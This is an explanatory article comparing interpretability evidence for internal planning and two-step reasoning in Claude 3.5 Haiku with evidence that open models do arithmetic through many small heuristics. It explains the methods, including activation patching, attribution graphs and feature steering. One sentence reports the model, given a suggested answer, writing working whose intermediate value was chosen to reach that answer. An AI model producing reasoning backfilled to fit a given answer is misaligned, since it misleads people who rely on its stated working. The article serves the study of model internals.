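# Do language models plan and reason internally or rely on many heuristics? What their internals show

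## What the question asks and how researchers look inside a model

Large language models are neural networks that developers train to continue text. Developers design the training procedure but do not specify what the model learns from it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the output is good, and those weights determine the methods the network uses to add two numbers or finish a poem. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover these methods by examining and altering the activity inside the network.

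Two studies seem to show language models working in quite different ways. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. As the model completed a rhyming couplet, they found internal activity representing "rabbit" before it had written any of the line that ends in that word. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four openly available models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found a large collection of units that each respond to a narrow numerical pattern, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180, rather than a general procedure for subtraction or a store of memorized answers. Many of these units slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and their combined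 effect gives 158 the highest score.

The output was fine in both cases, but the mechanism behind it affects what to expect on new problems. If a model uses a general procedure, a few hundred correct answers are good evidence about the many thousands that nobody has checked. If it uses a patchwork of narrow rules, those answers are evidence only about problems the rules cover, and the model can fail on others that look no harder to a person. The two findings are compatible because they come from different models doing different things, and one model could easily contain both kinds of mechanism. It is still an open question how general the mechanisms are and how often models use each kind.

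### What happens in a forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and other short strings. A number may be one token or several. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta and the main subject of Nikankin and colleagues' study, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. The model therefore has to produce the 158 in the subtraction example all at once and can't write one digit, borrow, and then write the next.

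One run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass, and it yields the next token. The picture of that run which much later work relies on comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can run to the tens of thousands in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

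new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory, where parts of the network can store information for later parts to read. Because the layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers added, and researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

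Attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In "The capital of France is", a head can copy information about France to the position of "is", where the model must produce the next word. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable computations. One produces the attention pattern, which is a set of weights over the earlier positions, and the other determines what to copy from them.

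The other part of each layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming vector. A neuron's activation is a single number that measures how strongly the pattern matches. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, and the MLP's contribution is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A neuron therefore has the form of a rule that adds a particular vector where a particular pattern occurs. Such rules can be parts of a general procedure or just a collection of separate heuristics, so their form alone doesn't show which a model has.

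After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The system uses these to select one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The main results on planning and heuristics concern what happens within such passes. When Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons "in its head", they mean during the forward pass, as opposed to in the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. Written working changes the problem a great deal, because each intermediate result becomes text that later passes can use. A model that must answer in the very next token has to combine any facts within the layers of a single pass. The couplet is a slightly different case. A line of verse takes several passes, and the later ones can use earlier internal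 activity through attention, but the model writes no plan down. A finding about how a model does sums in one pass is therefore weak evidence about how the same model does them when it can write out its working.

### Memorisation, heuristics, algorithms and plans

Suppose a model meets 47 + 38, and suppose that this sum never occurred in its training data.

Memorisation means storing specific inputs with their outputs. A model that had only memorised sums would have no stored answer for 47 + 38, and would at best return the answer to a similar sum.

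A heuristic is a rule that responds to a limited pattern in the input and raises the scores of plausible answers without computing the exact one. For example, a model could answer 47 + 38 using three heuristics. The first responds when one number ends in 7 and the other in 8, and raises the score of every answer ending in 5. The second responds when both numbers lie between 30 and 50, and raises everything from 60 to 100. The third responds when the first number is in the upper forties and the second in the upper thirties, and raises everything from 80 to 88. None of these rules computes the sum, but 85 is the only answer that all three favour, so it gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call a large set of such rules, which act independently and whose effects add up, a bag of heuristics. Unlike a lookup table, it can answer sums that were not in the training data. But if the third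 rule happened to respond only weakly to 47 + 38, the answers 65, 75, 85 and 95 would nearly tie.

An algorithm, in the sense that matters here, is a procedure that computes the exact answer for every input of its kind. The example Nikankin and colleagues have in mind is the column addition that children learn: 7 and 8 make 15, write 5, carry 1, then 4 and 3 and 1 make 8. Nothing in it depends on having met these numbers before, and the same steps work on numbers of twenty digits. (One can object that a bag of rules which reliably yields the right answer is an algorithm too, if an ugly one.)

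Test scores are a poor way to tell whether a model adds numbers using a lookup table, a large set of heuristics or column addition. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so all three methods could score 100 per cent on them. The differences would appear outside the tested range, but a failure there may have other causes, such as the way the model splits longer numbers into tokens, so researchers look inside the model.

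A reasoning step is an intermediate result that the network computes and on which the rest of the computation depends. The carried 1 is an example, and so is Texas if a model uses it to find the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the model combines such facts inside the forward pass, researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning, and they call the unstated middle term the bridge entity. Establishing dependence takes work because a model might have a stored association directly from Dallas to Austin, while activity for Texas is present but doesn't affect the answer.

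*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two further conditions for planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation of a word or idea that causes the model to produce it later than the next token. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to produce earlier words that fit it. For example, the text "She got 47 on the first paper and 38 on the second, so her total score was" should continue "an 85". The article comes before the number but depends on it. A model that improvises, choosing each word only as its turn comes, would tend to output "a", the more common article, and end up with "a 85". In a model that plans, a representation of 85 is already active at "was". The model is planning forward if that representation causes "85" to appear two tokens later, and planning backward if it also causes "an".

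Hanna and Ameisen use this strict standard because future words are often predictable from a model's activity even when nothing like a plan exists. For example, when a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, one could predict many of its future tokens from its internals, but the task requires no planning. They also consider "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent "Austin" later. But "is" would have come next even without that representation, so there is no backward planning.

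### Tools for reading and changing a model's activity

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the model's activity at a given layer and position. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer to a sum from a thousand possibilities. In Llama3-8B, the probes were highly accurate only at the last position of the prompt, from layer 16 upward. The researchers used this result to decide where to look next. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

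To find out about use, one has to interfere. Ablation sets the activity of some component to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures what the model loses. Researchers also run the test the other way round. They pick out a circuit, a subset of components that they suspect of doing the work, and replace everything outside it with averages. The share of the model's behaviour that survives is the circuit's faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

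faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) ÷ (full model − everything averaged)

where each term is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. A value of 1 means that the circuit on its own does as well as the whole model by this measure, and 0 means that it does no better than averages throughout. The two tests answer different questions, since removing a circuit shows whether the behaviour needs it and isolating the circuit shows whether it is enough. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

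Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity on one prompt with activity from another prompt. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three forward passes. In the first, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris", and the researcher saves its internal activity. In the second, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and outputs "Rome". The third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activity at one layer and one position with the saved activity from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the activity at that layer and position carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating this at every layer and position maps where that information is.

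For sums, Nikankin and colleagues patched activity from prompts such as "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =", one component at a time. Call the original answer r and the other prompt's answer r′, and write P and P* for the probabilities before and after the patch. Their measure of a component's importance is

½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) ÷ P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) ÷ P*(r) ]

which grows when the patch makes the foreign answer likelier or the original answer less likely.

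In steering, researchers add a vector to the residual stream, or turn an internal signal up or down, and record how the output changes. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, so adding more of the direction strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that this holds for some concepts and good counterexamples to the claim that it holds for all. They also caution that even if a direction steers a model towards refusing requests, the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

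Single neurons are often a poor choice of unit for these tools to act on, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers try to undo this mixing with a transcoder, a second network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a much larger set of units of which only a few are active at a time. The training penalises both prediction errors and activity, which pushes each unit to activate rarely and respond to something specific. Researchers call these units features, and label them by reading the passages of text on which they are most active and checking which output tokens they promote. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Nikankin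 and colleagues studied the models' own neurons instead, so their rules and Anthropic's features describe different units.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The rabbit and Dallas results both come from such graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to construct one by examining how a small 18-layer model completes the acronym of an invented organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model produces the single token "DAG".

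They first replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, which keeps the graph from repeating the same feature at layer after layer. With the largest transcoder they trained for the 18-layer model, the replacement model matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that were very easy for the original model or that it got wrong.

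Ameisen and colleagues correct for the shortfall with error terms. For the prompt under study, they record the difference between each real MLP's output and its transcoder's output, then add that difference back in as a constant. The corrected model now matches the original exactly on this prompt, but because the error terms guarantee the match, it is no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. In the graph, the error terms appear as nodes that have no inputs and that nobody can interpret, though they give some idea of how much the explanation leaves out.

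The method also keeps the attention patterns fixed from the real run, along with the scaling factors that the network uses to keep its vectors to a standard size. This makes each feature's effect on the input of a later feature linear, so doubling the earlier feature doubles its contribution. The resulting graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but it does not show why attention weighted the position the information came from. The word "National" barely appears in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences the attention patterns, which their method does not explain.

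The direct effect of one feature on another is then a product:

effect = activation of the source feature × weight between the two features

Researchers calculate the weight by carrying the vectors that the source feature writes forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention, then measuring how far they line up with the direction the target feature responds to. If a feature for "digital" had an activation of 4 and its weight to a feature for initial D were 0.5, the arrow between them would have a value of 2. The values of all the arrows into a feature, including those from error terms, add up to its total input.

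The graph is also much too big to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning step removes nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output, directly or through other nodes. By default, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain, so the researchers group features that play the same role. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and spellings, but for this prompt they matter only because the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. The result is a simple diagram in which "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own initial, and the initials jointly promote "DAG".

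At this stage the diagram is only a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test it in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of one group of features at a time and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. The group that promotes tokens starting with "DA" weakened when they suppressed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the diagram predicts.

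The method guarantees some of this agreement. It holds activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer must match the graph whatever the model is really doing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, which the procedure does not guarantee. They also settled their labels and groupings before measuring any effects.

Other groups can now make such graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a free software library released alongside Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The library computes the graphs for open models and lets users alter features and see the effect. Training the transcoders takes the most computation. Barez and colleagues cite about 3,844 hours on H100 processors for a full cross-layer set on Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google. Hanna and Ameisen used the library with simpler single-layer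 transcoders to look for planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, so researchers outside Anthropic can check the company's findings about it only on other models.

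## The case for internal reasoning and planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku routinely works out intermediate results inside the forward pass and uses them to produce its answers. They also claim that it often picks possible end words for a line of verse before starting the line, then writes the line to lead up to them. They see both as part of a broader pattern of highly abstract internal computation, and point to components that serve several languages and addition features that are active well outside arithmetic.

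The evidence comes from a small number of prompts that the researchers studied closely. They call these cases existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in some context but not how common it is. They gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. In each of the main cases, a simpler mechanism could have produced the same text, so the researchers altered the model's activity in ways that should affect the simpler and more sophisticated mechanisms differently.

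### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin" with a probability of 98 per cent. It could do this without any reasoning if, for example, the same question and answer had appeared in its training data. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a "regurgitating" model that has learned to output "Austin" without any knowledge of how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related.

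In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", because its members push the output towards the names of capital cities. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" groups raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a further group, "say Austin".

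As in the acronym graph, each label covers several slightly different features. One feature in the Texas group responds to law and government in the state, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas. Some of the "capital" features respond most strongly to that exact word, but another is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, so the group represents more than the English word.

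To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group at a time in the real model by setting its features to −2 times their normal values. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features fell to zero, while the "say a capital" features stayed close to normal. The model's top answers became Albany, at 34 per cent, and Sacramento, at 33 per cent. The model had lost the information about which state was involved but still produced a state capital. A stored answer to the whole sentence would have no separate parts for the state and the capital, so damaging it should make "Austin" less likely but would give no reason for Albany to replace it.

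When the researchers inhibited the "capital" features, the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features weakened, the Texas features stayed close to normal, and the most likely next word became "Texas". "Texas" was also the most likely word when they inhibited the "say a capital" features, with "Houston" among the less likely alternatives. Inhibiting the Texas features cut the probability of "Austin" to 6 per cent, and no other answer had a high probability. Inhibiting the "state" features had much less effect, leaving "Austin" at 91 per cent.

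These results also suggest that the last step looks rather like a pair of heuristics whose effects add up. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features makes the model favour words to do with Texas, and inhibiting the Dallas features makes it favour state capitals. Austin is the answer that fits both influences, much as 85 was the only answer that fitted all three rules for 47 + 38. The computation still counts as two-step reasoning, because the model has to get from Dallas to Texas before Texas can influence the answer.

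### Replacing Texas with California

The inhibition tests show that the answer depends on the Texas features, but inhibiting features can disrupt an output for many reasons. Replacing the features and checking whether the output changes to match is a more demanding test. Lindsey and colleagues first ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a graph of the same shape that led through California to Sacramento. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland run. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97 per cent probability.

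The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and the Dallas features were still active. If the model were only recalling a stored association between Dallas and Austin, or between the whole sentence and Austin, the California features could at most have disrupted the answer. Instead, the model named the capital of the state that the researchers had put in, so the later part of the computation can evidently use whichever state is represented at that point.

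They repeated the swap with four other places:

| Features injected in place of Texas | City in the source prompt | Strength of injection | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

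In every case the model named the capital of the injected place, even though the prompt asked about a "state" and three of the places were a province, a country and an empire. However, these three needed a much stronger injection than the American states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these three places may fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt sets up. The stronger injection makes the three results harder to interpret. At eight times the strength, features for the Byzantine Empire might promote "Constantinople" largely by themselves, since few other words are so closely tied to it. California and Georgia are better evidence for a component that takes in a state and helps produce its capital, because they worked with a weaker injection. Even so, all five swaps used the same prompt and well-known places, so they are little evidence of how the model handles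 obscure ones.

The graph also contains a direct connection from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, which bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) treat the prompt as an example of how language models work in general. They argue that a model's output typically comes from several parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and that it is a mistake to look for one mechanism behind each ability. On the Dallas prompt, all the routes lead to the same word, so the correct answer doesn't show which of them contributed most.

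The experiments give only a rough idea of how strong the shortcut is. It didn't prevent "Sacramento" from becoming the top answer in the California swap, or keep the probability of "Austin" above 6 per cent when the researchers inhibited the Texas features. But setting features to a negative value doesn't just remove them. It also pushes the model away from whatever they normally promote, so the shortcut might have more effect if the Texas features were merely absent. For places as familiar as Dallas and Austin, the model could perhaps get the right answer either through the shortcut or by first identifying Texas.

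According to *ADAG* (2026), a paper on labelling attribution graphs automatically, Arora and colleagues have since found circuitry very similar to Claude 3.5 Haiku's in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also recalls the state and then its capital.

### A diagnosis that the prompt never mentions

The steps are fairly explicit in the Dallas prompt, but a medical example leaves more for the model to fill in. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. The question is which one other symptom would be best to ask about. The model suggests visual disturbances, and its second choice is proteinuria, which is excess protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure,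 though the word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt.

Queloz and Beckmann describe how a model could reach this answer superficially. Medical texts often mention pregnancy, high blood pressure and visual disturbances together, so a model could learn to go straight from the words in the prompt to the suggested symptom. The attribution graph would then connect the features for those words directly to the features for visual problems, with no diagnosis between them.

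In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, the main route passes through a group of preeclampsia features. Pregnancy provides by far the strongest input to this group, followed by blood pressure, and the other symptoms contribute less. The preeclampsia features then activate features for further signs of the condition, including the two that the model suggests. The patient's symptoms also activate features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which are a plausible alternative explanation.

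The researchers then inhibited the preeclampsia features. The features for further signs of preeclampsia mostly fell to zero, and the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. Its explanation also changed, citing possible gallbladder or biliary disease. If the model had relied on direct associations between the words in the prompt and visual disturbances, inhibiting the diagnosis should have made little difference, because the prompt still contained the same words. The new suggestion was also sensible, since it was a symptom of the other condition that the model's features already represented.

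It is somewhat unclear what the researchers inhibited. Some features in the preeclampsia group respond most strongly to the name of the condition, but others respond to discussions of its symptoms, and a model relying on associations between symptoms might have those features too. The result shows that the answer depends on an internal cluster of knowledge about preeclampsia, but there is no sharp boundary between a diagnosis and a dense set of associations.

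Lindsey and colleagues also chose a textbook case with an obvious diagnosis. Their results on three similar prompts were mixed. In one, a severe headache that began at the gym activated features for bleeding around the brain, which led to a question about neck stiffness. In another, features for neck stiffness activated features for meningitis, which led to a question about a rash. In the third, about a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. It did so partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the blood supply to the heart, but these features received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish this condition from heart failure, but the researchers could not determine whether the model was comparing the two. They add that the model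 seems to use many heuristics in parallel on such prompts, some more clinically sound than others.

This limits how far the preeclampsia result generalizes. Queloz and Beckmann say that it can justify only local trust, which covers this type of diagnosis in this type of case, whereas a general procedure would justify trust across a wide range of problems. The connections between preeclampsia and its symptoms are specific facts the model has learned, and they wouldn't help with a disease whose connections it had learned badly. The evidence from Dallas for a general procedure is a little stronger, since the later part of that mechanism worked with states that the prompt never mentioned.

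### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues studied planning in rhyming couplets, where the second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. They describe two ways a model could write that second line. In pure improvisation, it writes most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then looks for a last word that fits both the sense and the sound. In planning, it has a possible last word from the start and writes a line that leads naturally to it.

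Anthropic reports that its researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected it to improvise, which seems the natural strategy for a system that learned to predict one word at a time. They thought the graph would contain two parallel paths that met at the last word, one ensuring that it made sense and the other that it rhymed. It is somewhat reassuring that they found the opposite of what they were looking for.

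The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking its most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the influences on "rabbit" backwards and found that many important ones came from the newline token at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it". These were ordinary features of the kind that are active when the model reads those words. They then fed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

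Changing the "rabbit" and "habit" features changed what the model wrote. This is the main reason to reject the explanation that "rabbit" was active at this point only because the first line mentions a carrot, and that the model made no use of the association later. The carrot also can't explain why "habit" was active.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they fixed the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and measured how changes at the newline affected the last word. Second, they had the model rewrite the whole second line 500 times for each change. The table gives the most likely endings.

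| Change at the newline | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word of a newly written line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | no ending above 7% | it 30%, no other word above 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
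| Replace the "it" rhyme with an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

The second row is the best evidence of how the model chooses the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model chose "habit" 95 per cent of the time, although the text it had to complete was still "His hunger was like a starving" and a starving habit makes very little sense. An improvising model would choose the last word from the line so far and the sound it had to match. Neither had changed, so "rabbit" should still have been the best choice. The model seems instead to have relied on the remaining candidate.

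The change of rhyme is weaker evidence of planning. An improvising model also needs a sound to match, and it might store that sound at the newline and retrieve it at the end of the line. It would then also produce "chimpanzee" after the change. However, when the researchers suppressed the "it" rhyme without replacing it, the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell to less than a tenth of its normal level. This supports the order in the graph, in which the sound leads to the candidate words.

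### Where the plan has its effect

To check whether the position mattered, the researchers repeated the same change at each token in turn. Each time, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and measured the probability that the line would end with "green". The change had an effect only at the newline.

This result suggests that the model stores the candidate words at one position and that later positions retrieve them from there through attention. It is hard to reconcile with pure improvisation. If the model decided on the last word only when it reached the end of the line, changes near the end should have had the greatest effect, and a change six words earlier should have had little or none. The result also makes it less likely that a strong enough push towards "green" would make the model write "green" wherever the researchers applied it.

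So far this is evidence of forward planning, since a representation at the newline causes the model to produce a particular word later. Backward planning requires the same representation to also affect the words in between. To test for this, the researchers made an attribution graph for "like", the fourth word of the second line. The "rabbit" features at the newline promoted a group of features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way for a line about a man's hunger to end with "rabbit".

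They tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" features and letting the model continue from "His hunger was". The activity of the comparison features fell to zero, and the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". If the model had been improvising, the word after "was" would have depended on the grammar and meaning of the text so far, neither of which ruled out a comparison. The new wording makes sense only given the coming word "habit", since a hunger is not usually described as "like" a habit.

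This experiment meets the strict standard that Hanna and Ameisen later set for planning. It is also a better demonstration than the "starving habit" result, where the researchers fixed the earlier words and the model could only choose how to finish. Here the model wrote the middle of the line itself and made it suit the new ending.

When the researchers injected "green", more than the last word of the line changed. The model wrote endings such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green" and "freeing it from the garden's green", which still follow on from the man and the carrot and reach "green" through a grammatical sentence. If the second line had been memorised verse, we would not expect changing one concept to produce a new and fairly sensible line. The new lines also no longer rhyme with "grab it". A model that checked the sound when it reached the last word should have rejected "green".

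The account also leaves some results for newly written lines unexplained. Without any intervention, about a third of the lines ended with "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". This proportion barely changed when the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", so these endings must have come about in some other way. The experiment doesn't show whether the model planned to use "it" all along or improvised. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also didn't make "habit" more common in new lines, although it had made "habit" almost certain when the rest of the line was fixed. The two words therefore don't simply replace each other, and the model has other ways to finish a couplet.

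### How often the model plans

To see whether the intervention worked beyond this one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model originally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

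The success rate is high for an intervention that takes features from one poem and applies them to others on unrelated subjects. This suggests that the model's ability to write towards a given word is fairly general and doesn't depend on having learned particular pairs of lines. The examples also suggest that the model uses the injected word's meaning as well as its spelling. In a poem about rain, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which the paper counts as a success although the line ends with a different animal.

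But the 25-poem test shows what the model does with a target that someone else has supplied, not how often it sets its own. The researchers report that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that either the model doesn't always plan, or it does but their transcoder sometimes lacks a feature for the planned word, which would leave the plan out of the graph. These explanations have quite different implications for how general the ability is, and the finding fits both.

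The 70 per cent figure also covers only the last words of lines, so it doesn't by itself show that the earlier words led up to the injected one, as backward planning requires. The sample lines suggest that they often did, since a phrase like "the path of a lone white" leads naturally to an animal. But the direct causal evidence about an intermediate word comes from "like" in the carrot couplet.

Lindsey and colleagues call the planning they found basic. They think it differs from mere prediction of future text because the model represents more than one possible ending at once, and pushing the model towards one of them changes how it writes the line. They also report that the model worked backwards outside poetry. Given a hard maths problem and a suggested answer, its written working included an intermediate value chosen so that the calculation would arrive at that answer.

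Joshua Batson, one of the paper's co-authors, said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* that planning is "probably happening all over the place", and called the poem the most compelling evidence the team had seen. His guess is reasonable, since the plan used ordinary word features and no machinery that seemed special to verse. But choosing the last word early is especially useful in rhyme, because a model that starts a line without choosing one may have no good way to end it. In most prose, a model could often improvise an acceptable end to the sentence.

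## The case that arithmetic is done by many small heuristics

The mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku contain recognisable intermediate results, such as Texas or "rabbit", that later parts of the computation use. The column method that children learn for arithmetic also consists almost entirely of intermediate results, but Nikankin and colleagues found no such procedure when they looked inside four open models. They argue that the models use a bag of heuristics instead.

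The study, which Nikankin and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is broader than the attribution graphs, each of which covers only one prompt. The researchers sorted thousands of neurons by their behaviour across all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, then used the result to predict which neurons the model would need for a particular problem.

### Models and prompts

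The four models are Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers gave them no extra training on arithmetic, because they wanted to know what ordinary language-model training produces. Each prompt contains no worked examples, only four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. Both numbers lie between 0 and 300. The answer must be a single token, which rules out negative answers and allows answers up to about 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two. In division only the whole-number part counts, so 45 ÷ 4 should give 11.

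The models differ a great deal in how many of these problems they get right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The Llama results matter most for the argument. Finding crude rules in a model that gets 4 per cent of its subtractions right would mainly explain why it is bad at subtraction. (The older models' division scores also overstate their ability, because half of the division problems have the answer 0.) The Llama models are good at arithmetic, so whatever mechanism they use mostly works. But Llama3-8B still gets about one multiplication in six wrong, and a model applying a correct algorithm would have no obvious reason to fail on some pairs of small numbers and not others.

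To find the mechanism behind correct answers, the researchers used only problems that the model got right. They used 100 per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it.

### Finding the circuit

They began by patching activations, one MLP layer or attention head at a time. The results for Llama3-8B suggest a fairly simple flow of information. The first MLP layer adds information about each number at that number's own position. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign, where the model produces its answer. One head copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number, and each carries information only about the token it copies from.

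The heads that copy the two numbers are in layers 15 and 16 of 32, so the numbers come together about halfway through the network. This fits the earlier probe result, in which the correct answer became readable from layer 16 onwards. For addition and subtraction, the circuit contains only MLPs after the copying heads, so these MLPs must turn the two numbers into an answer.

The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operators, though this is a little less impressive because the circuit still included every MLP in the model at this stage. It needed only six attention heads for addition, subtraction or division. Multiplication needed 20 and reached a faithfulness of only 0.90, so the account is least complete for the operation at which Llama3-8B is worst.

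### From layers to single neurons

The next step was to break the later MLPs down into neurons. The output of an MLP layer is

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where each a is a neuron's activation and each v is its output vector, which the researchers call its value vector. Because the output is a simple sum, they could patch one neuron's activation at a time and measure the effect on the answer. Very few neurons had a large effect. When they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the total, and replaced the others with averages, the circuit remained highly faithful. There are 16 such layers in Llama3-8B, which makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. The researchers analysed the operators separately, since about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each one are unique to it.

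They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers to see what it responds to. To see what it promotes, they used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the network's final step, from vector to scores, directly to the neuron's value vector. This shows which numbers the neuron would promote if its output went straight to the end of the network. The table shows some of the neurons they found in Llama3-8B.

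| Operation | What the neuron responds to | Some of the numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
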